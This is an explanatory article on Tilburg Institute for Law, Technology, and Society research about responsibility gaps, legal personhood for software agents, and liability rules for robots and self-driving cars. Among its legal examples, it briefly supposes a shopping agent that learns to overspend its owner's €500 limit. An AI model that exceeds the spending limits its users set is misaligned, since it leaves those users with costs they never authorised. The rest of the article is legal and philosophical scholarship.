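# Responsibility and accountability for autonomous systems: research at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society

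## The accountability gap and the question of legal personhood, 2004 to 2010

The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) is a research department of Tilburg Law School in the Netherlands. Lawyers, ethicists and social scientists there study how technology changes social life and how regulators should respond. The institute had 25 researchers when FIDIS, a European research network of the 2000s, published its page *TILT Institute for Law, Technology, and Society*. In 2019 it merged with the Tilburg Law and Economic Center into a larger department, according to citizenscience.eu's *Tilburg University*, though Tilburg University still lists staff under TILT in 2026.

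Since the late 2000s, researchers at TILT have asked who should answer for the harm an autonomous system causes. An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction; the term does not imply free will. The researchers first asked whether the law should treat some software as a person. They later studied liability rules for robots, how people assign responsibility in practice, and trust.

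### Blame, explanation and payment

A person is morally responsible for an outcome if she can properly be praised or blamed for it, or if she has a duty to bring it about. Accountability is an obligation to explain what happened, and answer for it, to someone who can demand this. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to undergo a penalty. In practice, one can exist without another. If a robot injures a customer, its manufacturer may owe a regulator an explanation and the customer money, even though none of its engineers did anything blameworthy. Strict liability makes this separation explicit by requiring someone to pay whether or not anyone proves fault.

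The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out three conditions that most philosophical accounts of blame share: the person must have contributed causally to the outcome, with some control over it; she must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences; and she must have been free to act otherwise. Computers can make each condition harder to meet. So many people contribute to a large system that it is hard to say who did what (the problem of many hands). Judges in several US states have relied on risk scores without fully understanding how they were calculated, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Software that issues speeding tickets or decides on benefits leaves little discretion to the officials who deal with the public.

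The same entry reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned against considering only liability. Once a court has decided who must pay, everyone else is excused, whereas accountability extends to everyone who contributed to the outcome.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. Matthias had worked as a programmer before he turned to philosophy, and he based his argument on how such machines work.

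1. People can justly hold someone responsible only for what that person controlled. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. The operator has it while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
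4. Better engineering or supervision will not restore that control. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and many machines run too fast for a human supervisor or have information the supervisor lacks.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody can justly take responsibility.

A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Matthias illustrates the third premise with a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this wait, even though it may be able to prove mathematically that the system will eventually reach the lowest overall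 waiting time.

In Matthias's account, the programmer loses control gradually. She can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system, but a neural network contains only numerical weights, which she cannot interpret directly. If the network keeps learning in use, even her tests go out of date. Matthias thinks societies will not give up such machines, since simpler programs cannot do the same work, so moral practice and legislation will have to deal with the gap.

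Most of the weight falls on the first premise, and Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject it. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who knows that she might have a seizure, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. At the moment of the crash she controls nothing. She is responsible all the same, because she knew the risk and chose to take it. Lauwaert and Oimann say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or an owner who sets off in a self-driving car: neither can tell when an accident will happen, but both know what kinds of accident can. They concede that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. (Ann-Katrien Oimann is now an assistant professor at TILT; according to Tilburg University, she did her doctoral research, on responsibility for autonomous weapons, at KU Leuven and the Royal Military Academy of Belgium.)

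Matthias partly anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he says that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their optimum, does not guarantee against errors and so is no use in assigning responsibility. But the epileptic driver also has only a statistic to go on, and that seems to be enough for blame. His argument is therefore strongest for surprising kinds of harm and weak for familiar kinds whose timing is unpredictable. Some of the disagreement predates computers. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the debate to long-standing disputes in the theory of responsibility, including one over how much weight to give reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

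A second difficulty is that Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. His argument about the first applies poorly to the second, since legislators can make people pay for things they did not control. In one of his own examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Whether a gap in blame leaves anyone uncompensated depends on the law, and the first Tilburg work addresses that question.

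### From a European project to a law journal

The work began in FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), an EU-funded research network that included TILT. A 2008 FIDIS report examined the legal position of pseudonyms, avatars and software agents in continental European law. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle rewrote the report as an academic article for legal scholars, *Bridging the accountability gap* (2009), adding robots and a longer review of the common-law literature. Of the three, only Bert-Jaap Koops was at TILT. Mireille Hildebrandt, a philosopher of law, worked in Rotterdam and Brussels, and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle, a mathematician, worked in Bern and Lausanne.

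The journal version, *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010), appeared in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*. It starts from the distance between an acting program and its principal, the person or company on whose behalf it acts. Distance can mean that nobody can find the principal, as with an eBay seller behind a user name, or that the principal did not determine in any detail what the program did. Some programs must consult their owner on every decision that affects the owner's rights or property. Others decide for themselves within strict limits, and the most autonomous have full discretion in serving the owner's interests, for instance in managing a stock portfolio. An accountability gap arises when the distance is so large that no one can identify the person behind the action or call that person to account.

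Much of the article depends on a distinction between three kinds of agent. An *automatic* agent follows a predefined procedure. An *autonomic* agent can change its own program in order to reach a goal better, so its actions are not entirely predictable, but it has no consciousness. An *autonomous* agent sets its own objectives and the principles it lives by, and for that it needs self-consciousness, the capacity to reflect on its actions as its own. In this vocabulary the learning machines that worried Matthias are autonomic, and so far only humans are autonomous. (Elsewhere in these pages "autonomous system" keeps its ordinary, weaker meaning.)

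Koops and colleagues admit that the lower boundary is blurred. A fixed program that uses random numbers can be as unpredictable as one that rewrites itself, and the line between automatic and autonomic may depend on an arbitrary threshold. They care more about the upper boundary, because they think blame and criminal guilt make sense only above it.

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. It does not require a mind: companies and associations have it, and so do ships in some legal systems. It can also come in degrees. A limited legal person can make contracts and pay compensation when something goes wrong, while a full legal person can also commit crimes and claim the rights that now belong to human beings.

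### The camera, and who pays for it

The new agents pose three challenges. First, courts have to determine what the law is when an agent does something its principal did not intend. Second, someone has to enforce that law, which may cost more than the loss at issue if the principal is hard to trace or lives in another jurisdiction. The third challenge is remote. If an agent ever became self-conscious, lawmakers would have to decide whether to give it full legal standing, including rights and criminal responsibility.

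In the example given for the first, a software bug causes a shopping agent to buy a camera outside its preset price range. Is the contract void, because the user never intended the purchase? Or must he pay, and can he then recover the money from the producer, programmer or seller of the software? Koops and colleagues don't answer these questions, but their proposals imply answers. Suppose the limit was €500 and the camera cost €800.

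In the short term, they say, courts can stretch existing law. A contract normally requires an intention to be bound, and a court can find that intention in the user's general decision to let the agent shop for him. On this approach the agent counts as his tool, and he owes the camera shop €800. Declaring the contract void would spare him but leave the shop with the loss. The legal scholars Tom Allen and Robin Widdison had pointed out in 1996 that traders would dislike this, because a shop often cannot tell what sort of program it is dealing with and so would not know which of its sales were binding.

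Whether the user gets his €300 back depends on product liability, and the bug gives him grounds for complaint. This is an easy case by Matthias's candle test, since the manufacturer is responsible for a program that breaks its own specification. The case would be harder if there were no bug and the agent had learned to treat the limit as a rough guide after the user approved several purchases slightly above it. Nothing would be defective, no one else would clearly be at fault, and the user would bear the full €800.

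The first objection that Koops and colleagues raise against their own short-term answer is that calling an autonomic agent a tool is a legal fiction, because the user cannot foresee the agent's contracts with enough confidence or control them by precise orders. The fiction protects the shop by putting the risk on the user, which may discourage people from using helpful software. Koops and colleagues mention two ways to soften this effect within existing law. Legislators can write special rules for electronic agents, as some jurisdictions had already done, and a cautious user can set up a company to act as the agent's principal.

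For the middle term, they combine earlier proposals into a more ambitious arrangement. Its simplest form is a public register of agents. If the register only names the principal, the user still owes the €800, but the shop can find him. If registration comes with insurance, the shop can claim on the policy when an agent goes wrong.

The full version adds limited personhood with strict liability. The agent itself is liable for its contracts and mishaps, but not in criminal or moral matters. It pays with its own money, which it might earn through a small commission on each transaction, probably topped up by insurance.

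If the program that bought the camera had legal personhood, it could be an agent in the legal sense, and the shop could sue it for exceeding its authority. The shop would claim its loss from the program's funds and insurer, without having to prove fault. The user would pay only if he had led the shop reasonably to believe that the program was allowed to spend €800, or if he ratified the purchase afterwards, for example by keeping the camera. Under some earlier proposals, the register would state the limits of each agent's competence. A shop that could have looked up the €500 limit would find it hard to claim that it had been misled.

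Users still supply the money, through the commissions and premiums they pay to use agents. This spreads the loss from an occasional bad purchase across all users, so no single user gets an unexpected bill. If the agent's funds and insurance run out, the shop bears the remaining loss.

### What limited personhood adds

The second objection concerns identity. In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow argued that agents spread across a network may change form so much that no one can identify a continuing individual to hold liable. He proposed a registry of certified, insured agents, with compensation even when nobody could establish what had caused the damage. Koops and colleagues reply that it is unclear how a registry would work for an agent without stable boundaries. They add that making the agent itself liable could leave victims worse off than the tool approach, under which they could at least sue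 the user. The shop might hold a registration that no longer matches any identifiable program, while the supposed owner denies having given the shop any reason to think the purchase was his.

They also ask what limited personhood adds to other legal solutions. In the camera example, it seems to add less than the term implies. The register and the insurance protect the shop, and a legislator could require both of the user without making the agent a legal person. Personhood mainly benefits the owner, whose liability it can cap, much as a limited company caps that of its shareholders. Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner, who proposed a limited-liability agent under German law in 2003, counted this as an advantage because owners have little direct influence over what such agents do.

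This advantage has a drawback, because a company that can lose no more than the sum it has registered has less reason to be careful about what it releases. The European Parliament nevertheless suggested a status of "electronic person" for robots in 2017. Matthias had himself argued for machines as bearers of rights in a 2007 dissertation, but when The Irish Times (2023) asked him about the gap, he said that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

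### Full personhood

Koops and colleagues reserve full personhood for the long term and for entities that become self-conscious. They choose this criterion because calling someone to account forces her to reflect on what she did as her own action, and they hold that intentional action arises out of this exchange. An autonomic agent responds to its surroundings and may change its behaviour after a complaint, but it does not reflect on its actions as its own.

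They do not settle how anyone would establish that a machine had crossed the line. Following the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who opened the debate in 1992, they leave that to future evidence. They remark that if a machine simulated consciousness as a strategy for claiming rights, one would be tempted to credit it with at least some.

Matthias's dissertation had set a less demanding standard. He listed five conditions for legal responsibility, including intentionality and second-order desires (desires about one's own desires), and interpreted them functionally, so that a machine could meet them by behaving in the right way. He even thought that courts could usefully punish machines, because retribution is effective when it satisfies the victim. Koops and colleagues find this argument for punishment unconvincing because, they say, retribution in criminal law does not depend on how the individual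 victim feels. They suggest that a machine with limited personhood could owe compensation under private law, while a human being or a company answered for the same harm under criminal law.

### How well the 2010 verdict holds

They concluded that interpreting and extending existing law worked well enough for the agents of 2010. Limited personhood might become useful as agents grew more autonomic, perhaps "sooner rather than later" for software agents. Both conclusions have less support than the article's 65 pages might suggest. It discusses no court case about a contract made by an agent and gives no figures on disputes. The first conclusion rests on a point of doctrine, that judges can stretch the notion of intention.

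The summary of the 2009 report presents limited personhood as the report's own conclusion, calling it "probably" a good solution. The closing pages of the 2010 article attribute this view to the majority of the literature. According to the article's notes, three of the six bodies of work it reviews at length hold this view.

The verdict was also conditional, since on their own reasoning it would fail if users could no longer foresee what their agents might agree to, or if tracing the user cost more than the loss. One can happen without the other. If an agent pays from its user's own account, the shop has little trouble finding someone to sue. But if the user's instruction was as loose as "find me a good camera", the user is worse off, because almost any purchase might fall within it. A register of principals would add little in such a case, and the open question would be how much of an unexpected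 bill the user should have to pay.

Registers and rules of agency also work best between parties who have chosen to deal with each other. The shop can check the register before it ships the camera. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and it injures a small child in the apartment. The child made no contract and had no register to consult, so her claim depends on the ordinary law of accidents and defective products.

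## Liability rules for robots and self-driving cars, 2012 to 2026

Tilburg researchers next took up the ordinary law of accidents and defective products, in a European project called RoboLaw. The project began on 1 March 2012 with €1,497,966 from the European Union, according to its *Project Description*, out of a total budget of about €1.9 million. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, coordinated it. The other partners were the universities of Tilburg and Reading, LMU Munich, and Humboldt University in Berlin. Tilburg received about €455,000 of the EU money, the largest share after Pisa's.

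The partners thought robots too varied for a single "robot law", so they examined four kinds in depth. TILT studied automated cars, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Pisa and Munich covered surgical robots, and Pisa alone covered prostheses and care robots. The project published its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* on 22 September 2014. Two days later it presented them at the European Parliament, according to Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). For cars, the guidelines recommended that insurance, rather than product liability, compensate accident victims, according to Live Science's *Robot Laws*.

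### The case for changing the rules

The project's main conclusions appeared in a journal article, *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017). The article starts from the two purposes of liability. The prospect of paying gives producers a reason to take care, and the payment compensates victims if an accident happens. European lawmakers wanted the 1985 directive on defective products to achieve both, so they made producers strictly liable for harm caused by a defect.

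Leenes and colleagues doubt that this strictness makes products safer. Suppose an extra sensor costs €100 per car and prevents accidents that would cost €150 on average. A producer who is liable only for carelessness will fit the sensor, because a court would consider it careless not to. A strictly liable producer will also fit it, to save €50. If the sensor costs €200, neither producer will fit it. The two rules differ only for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The strictly liable producer pays for those too, and buys insurance to cover them. Leenes and colleagues cite a review of American law by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell as evidence, and suggest that a producer's reputation improves safety more than liability does.

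The sensor example assumes that a court can find out what the producer failed to do, which is harder with a robot. According to CORDIS's summary, the project found that it is difficult to link damage to anyone's conduct when hardware, self-learning software, sensors and the surroundings may have caused it together. A careless producer may then escape liability under a fault rule but still have to pay under a strict one, provided the victim can show a defect. So strict liability might make robots safer, even if it does little for the safety of simpler products.

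A producer can insure cheaply against a risk that it can estimate, but the risk from an artificial hand is hard to estimate. The same malfunction could cause a stain if the hand is holding a glass, or a fatal crash if it is holding a steering wheel. Leenes and colleagues fear that producers facing such open-ended risks will delay or abandon useful products, and that companies outside Europe will then develop them to their own standards and later sell them in Europe.

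Leenes and colleagues name no robot that liability has kept off the market, and one of their own examples is evidence against such an effect. In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability for any of its cars in autonomous mode. Leenes and colleagues take this as a sign that producers will accept liability once the technology is good enough, but it could equally mean that liability deters large carmakers less than the researchers suppose.

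Their most distinctive claim is that a product's social desirability, not its autonomy, should determine whether it gets different liability rules. They cite earlier work by their co-author Andrea Bertolini, so this part of the argument comes from Pisa rather than Tilburg. On this view, the maker of an artificial hand might be exempt from liability, with a separate fund for victims, because the hand does so much for disabled people. A robot lawnmower may be far more autonomous, but that would not justify exempting its maker.

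Autonomy is hard to leave out of the case for relieving makers of liability. That case requires a product that is both desirable and unpredictable, and autonomy is one of the main reasons a robot's behaviour is hard to predict. Wheelchairs are as desirable as artificial hands, but nobody proposes to exempt their makers, because the risks are familiar and insurable.

### The evidence from small aircraft

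Leenes and colleagues cite American aviation as evidence that liability can cripple an industry. By the early 1990s Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. Owners could sue over any plane these companies had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. In 1994 Congress ended the makers' product liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. All three companies soon returned to the market.

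In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, the economists Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used this law to test whether people take more care of a product when they can no longer sue its maker. Their working paper of the same title (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) gives the theory. Suppose a crash costs $1 million, of which the maker bears $800,000 and the owner $200,000. Because neither bears the full loss, each skips some precautions that would be worth their cost. If the law moves the whole loss to the owner, he should become more careful and the maker less so, and researchers normally can't separate the two effects in accident figures. But this law shifts the loss when a plane turns 18, long after it was built, so the design stays the same and only the owner's incentives change.

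Helland and Tabarrok combined the federal aircraft register with accident records for 1982 to 2003. From more than 210,000 aircraft they sampled 20,000, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the sample to match the full fleet. A rough first comparison suggested that accidents had become 38% less likely for the older planes, but the published estimate is about 13.6%, as Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes and flew less at night, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Accidents without a mechanical failure, over which pilots have most control, fell notably.

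Leenes and colleagues misread this study. They call the industry "commercial aviation", although the law dealt with small aircraft outside the airlines. They also infer that the makers' investment in safety did not appear to decline, which the study cannot show because its method depends on holding the makers' design choices fixed. Their argument needs this inference, since they want to know whether producers would stay careful with less liability.

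The study's finding applies to robots only where the user can prevent accidents. Helland and Tabarrok expect the effect to be unimportant for products whose users have little control. A passenger in a fully automated car has little control, and a pedestrian in front of it has even less influence over its design or upkeep. The finding is more relevant to a driver who has to supervise a partly automated car, or to an owner who keeps postponing a software update.

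A second aviation study gives better support to the worry about useful products. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that the industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% over 1981–2000. Liability could do similar harm if it kept people in human-driven cars after safer automated ones were ready. But aircraft makers were liable for planes they had built over decades, a backlog that a company with a new robot doesn't have.

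### Schellekens on delay

Maurice Schellekens, a senior researcher at TILT, studied liability for self-driving cars with RoboLaw funding. *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (Schellekens, 2015) distinguishes two levels of safety. At the lower level, automated cars cause fewer and less severe accidents overall than human drivers do, and at the higher level they avoid every accident that the best human driver could have avoided. Society benefits as soon as cars reach the lower level, but manufacturers will feel comfortable only at the higher. The chilling effect is the part of the delay between reaching the two levels that comes from fear of liability and bad publicity.

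The fear has a basis in the legal test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", and nobody yet knows what people may expect of an automated car. Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year and automated cars would kill 60, but an attentive human would have avoided 20 of the 60 fatal crashes. In each of those 20 cases, the family's lawyer can point out that a good driver would have braked. The manufacturer can reply only that automated cars kill fewer people overall, and it can't prove that until the cars are in large-scale use.

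Disclaimers won't help much. In a 2004 case against an airport manager, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a warning is an adequate safeguard only if one can expect people to act on it and so avoid the danger. Legal writers apply the same rule to products.

Schellekens does not try to measure the delay, and he allows that competition between carmakers could bring the launch forward. He proposes compulsory insurance, under which the insurer pays the victim and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. He keeps this second step because liability was still needed to deter bad manufacturers in 2015, when certification authorities were far from able to specify what would make an automated car roadworthy.

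The remedy depends on insurers choosing carefully which manufacturers to sue. Schellekens expects them to pursue those that make unsafe cars and spare those that make safe cars but have had bad luck, because insurers benefit when there are fewer accidents. But an insurer that has paid a claim also has a financial reason to recover the money, even if the car has a good safety record. Schellekens concedes that some will sue to recover it. If they all did, manufacturers would pay about as much as before and face opponents with better lawyers.

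### One crash, three ways to pay

Suppose a fully automated car turns right at a junction and hits a cyclist who is going straight on. She breaks a leg, and her lost wages and other costs come to €40,000. The car's owner was reading in the front seat, as the design allowed, and the car had not signalled him to take over.

Under the driver-fault rule that British law applies to ordinary cars, the cyclist has to prove that the driver was careless. German law presumes the driver's fault but lets him disprove it. He would have a good chance of avoiding liability under either rule, since he did nothing he was not supposed to do. If he wins and the cyclist has no other claim, she bears the €40,000 loss herself. Britain has since made a separate rule for self-driving cars. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer directly liable to the victim, who does not have to prove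 that the driver was at fault.

Many European countries also hold a car's owner or registered holder liable, which helps her considerably. In the Netherlands, she would need to show that the car was involved in the accident and that it caused her injury. The owner could avoid liability only by proving *force majeure*, an outside cause beyond his control, which is difficult. His compulsory insurance would pay. But the Dutch rule mainly protects people like cyclists and pedestrians. If she had been driving another car, or if the owner himself had been injured, the rule would not apply, and the injured person would have to base a claim on a driver's carelessness or a defective product.

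An injured person who brings a product liability claim under the 1985 directive must prove her damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. The manufacturer has the software and probably the best records of what the sensors detected, so she will need an expert and may face a long lawsuit. Even if she proves all three, the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the car on the market.

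Under Sweden's no-fault scheme, a pedestrian hit by a car claims on that car's insurance and has to show only that she was hurt in a traffic accident involving it. Someone hurt while travelling in a car claims on the policy of the car she was in. Motorists pay for the scheme through their premiums. Victims can still sue the person responsible, but hardly any do, because claiming on the insurance is much easier.

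Schellekens thinks other countries should seriously consider the Swedish model, and he returned to the idea in *No-fault compensation schemes for self-driving vehicles* (2018). His 2015 article also explains that the model would be hard to copy because Swedish social insurance bears many accident costs and cannot reclaim them from traffic insurers. In a country with less generous social insurance, the car's insurer would have to pay more of the €40,000. If the scheme covered only automated cars, they might cost more to insure than ordinary ones, which would be hard to justify when they are supposed to be safer.

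### Who answers for the crash?

The cyclist in Sweden has been compensated, but nobody has had to explain why the car turned into her path. Nissenbaum objected that liability excuses everyone except the person who pays. A no-fault scheme excuses that person too, because the insurer pays without having done anything wrong. Schellekens accepts that the Swedish system also lacks the deterrent function of liability law, though he notes that accident-prone vehicles such as heavy motorcycles may attract higher premiums. A car model with a poor accident record would presumably become more expensive to insure, and so harder to sell.

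Leenes and colleagues would answer that regulators can set strict technical standards that a product must meet before it can be sold, while a separate scheme spreads the cost of the accidents that still happen. The strength of this answer depends on the standards, and in 2015 Schellekens could object that nobody knew how to write them for automated cars. That objection is weaker now, since the EU adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, and its AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in other fields.

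Even good standards deal only with safety, so they address the worry about careless manufacturers but not the one about accountability. An official who approved the car two years before the crash cannot explain to the cyclist what went wrong at the junction. Someone would have to investigate the accident and publish the findings, and a no-fault scheme can pay without an investigation.

### What lawmakers did

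In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider new liability rules for robots. Its resolution, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), says that people who develop and sell AI must be prepared to accept legal liability for its quality. It also lists possible solutions, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. This last idea resembles the limited personhood that Koops and his co-authors had discussed for the medium term. As SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* explains, the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are simple tools in someone's hands. A month later, Leenes and colleagues denied that autonomy was the reason to change the rules.

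RoboLaw reached the Parliament mainly through Pisa. In a paper for its legal affairs committee, published in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014), Bertolini and Palmerini proposed adjusting insurance law for driverless cars and mentioned legal personhood as a possibility for personal robots. The Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* credits the project with contributing to the Parliament's work and names the same two people. Any influence from Tilburg was indirect, through its share in the common guidelines.

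Electronic personhood went no further, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The Commission instead proposed two directives in September 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue over someone's fault. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

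The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so a car put on the market in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if it crashes in 2030. Member states must change their own laws by the same date. In the Netherlands, the rules belong in Book 6 of the Civil Code.

The cyclist would have an easier product claim if the car were newer. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and a court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the car was defective. The court must also presume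 a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she can show that the defect or link is likely.

Leenes and colleagues wanted to ease liability for the makers of some desirable products. The directive does nearly the opposite, strengthening claims against producers in general with no exemption for artificial limbs. It fits better with Schellekens's view that manufacturers should remain liable, although it does not stop insurers from recovering every payout from them. Neither directive would have created a no-fault scheme.

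The disclosure rule also affects accountability, because a manufacturer that must hand over its records has begun to explain what happened. But in the Dutch version of the crash, the cyclist has little reason to sue the manufacturer, because the owner's insurer pays her. The insurer may then take over her claim and ask for the records, and it can settle without showing them to her.

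## Responsibility as a practice: Merel Noorman's work, 2009 to 2026

Merel Noorman, who joined TILT in the late 2010s, has studied how people work out who should explain a crash or take the blame for it. These questions are harder for a legislature to settle than who pays. Her central claim is that people negotiate who is responsible for a machine. The machine's abilities affect the negotiation but don't decide the outcome.

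She made the case in two papers on military robots. Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013, in print 2014) looks at how the US armed forces adapted to drones. In *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), Noorman and Deborah Johnson ask what people mean when they call such a machine autonomous. Johnson was a professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia.

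### What the word "autonomous" conceals

Noorman and Johnson complain that people who debate military robots treat autonomy as a black box, using the word as a metaphor without asking what the designers have built. Engineers often mean something modest by it. Their 2014 magazine article, *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, mentions high-level automation, the ability to navigate using a model of the surroundings, and simple responsiveness to sensors.

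Some drones that people call autonomous can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it by themselves, which is a very different task from choosing a target in combat. They may fly autonomously only in normal conditions. When something irregular happens, an operator may have to step in, so she needs to know at every moment what the aircraft is doing. The word "autonomous" hides how the designers have divided the work between her and the machine. Once that division is clear, one can ask whether her display shows her enough to step in on time, and who decided that this was enough.

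This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Matthias, who described how particular learning programs work. Johnson and Noorman answer him differently, arguing that people will still understand a learning machine at some level even if they can't predict what it will do in a given situation. The important question is then whether the machine is reliable and safe enough for its task. If people release a machine without knowing how it will behave, the resulting responsibility gap comes from their decision, not from the machine's complexity.

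### How duties changed when drones arrived

Johnson and Noorman define responsibility practices as the established ways in which people in a community understand, evaluate and distribute responsibility. A new engineer learns her duties from manuals, codes of ethics and colleagues. If she neglects those duties, a colleague may speak to her about it, or her manager may raise it at her annual evaluation. After a disaster such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession. People still disagree about some practices. When a search engine returns pornography, for example, some blame the person who typed the query, and others blame the engine's designers or the website's owners.

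New technology unsettles these arrangements. Pilots had to learn new skills to fly drones, and commanders had to develop new strategies. The armed forces wrote new procedures, changed how they made decisions, and had to work out again who was responsible for what. People outside the forces joined in through the public debate on drone warfare. In 2014, Johnson and Noorman thought the United States was still developing the norms and laws it needed.

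The example shows that duties can move, but pilots flew these drones from the ground, so the armed forces were mostly dividing duties among people who still controlled the weapon. The example is therefore weaker evidence about weapons that pick their own targets. Noorman is also careful to write that negotiations determine whether people "are and will be considered to be responsible", and a community can consider someone responsible who isn't.

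### Before, during and after Tilburg

Noorman did this work before she came to Tilburg. She studied artificial intelligence and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technology, and wrote a doctoral thesis at Maastricht in 2009 on analogies between humans and artificial agents. When Johnson and Noorman (2014) published their recommendations, she was a postdoctoral fellow at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. Tilburg's research portal marks *Responsibility Practices and Unmanned Military Technologies* as "externally published", along with *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (2014), which she and Johnson wrote for *Military Review*.

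She was at TILT by 17 May 2019, when she gave a talk on the practice approach, *AI and responsibility* (2019), at a conference in Tilburg. She brought the idea of responsibility practices with her to Tilburg and continued to work on it there. Tilburg University lists her as assistant professor in AI, robotics, and science and technology studies. By December 2025 she had moved to the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, where she is associate professor of responsible AI.

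Noorman also wrote the 2012 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing and moral responsibility. She revised it in 2018 and in 2023, when she was at TILT. Most of the entry surveys other people's ideas.

### Six overdoses

One of the cases in the entry is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found errors in the software, a badly designed interface and too little testing. They also found exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability and poor follow-up when hospitals reported accidents.

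The case makes it hard to apply the first condition for blame, that a person causally contributed to the outcome and had some control over it. Each failing might have been harmless without the others, and Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Noorman doesn't infer from this problem of many hands that nobody was responsible, since many of the people involved could have acted differently. The difficulty is finding the right person to answer for what happened and make amends.

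The second condition is knowledge. One operator testified that she had got used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient. People can also trust a computer too much. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two warships nearby had identified the plane correctly but didn't object, because their captains assumed that the cruiser's advanced Aegis system gave its crew better information.

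Noorman illustrates the third condition, freedom to act otherwise, with other examples, such as a lock that prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Some drivers got round early versions with an air pump, which supports her view that technology shapes what people do without determining it. The Therac-25 operator was less constrained than a driver with such a lock. She could presumably have stopped the treatment, but she could hardly have done so at every message if most of them were harmless.

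The Therac-25 did not learn, so Matthias's argument does not apply to it. It was hard to find someone to blame because of how people had built, sold and supervised an ordinary program.

### Why people escape blame, or get too much of it

Nissenbaum drew a similar lesson in the 1990s. As Noorman reports, she identified four barriers to accountability:

- Many people contribute to a system, and each can point to the others.
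- Developers and users accept bugs as an unavoidable part of large programs.
- People blame the computer.
- Companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim responsibility for how well it works, often in the licence agreement.

All four are habits or rules that people could change. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive weakens the fourth by treating software as a product. The first is harder to remove by law, and Nissenbaum wanted a "culture of accountability" in which everyone connected to an outcome has to answer for it.

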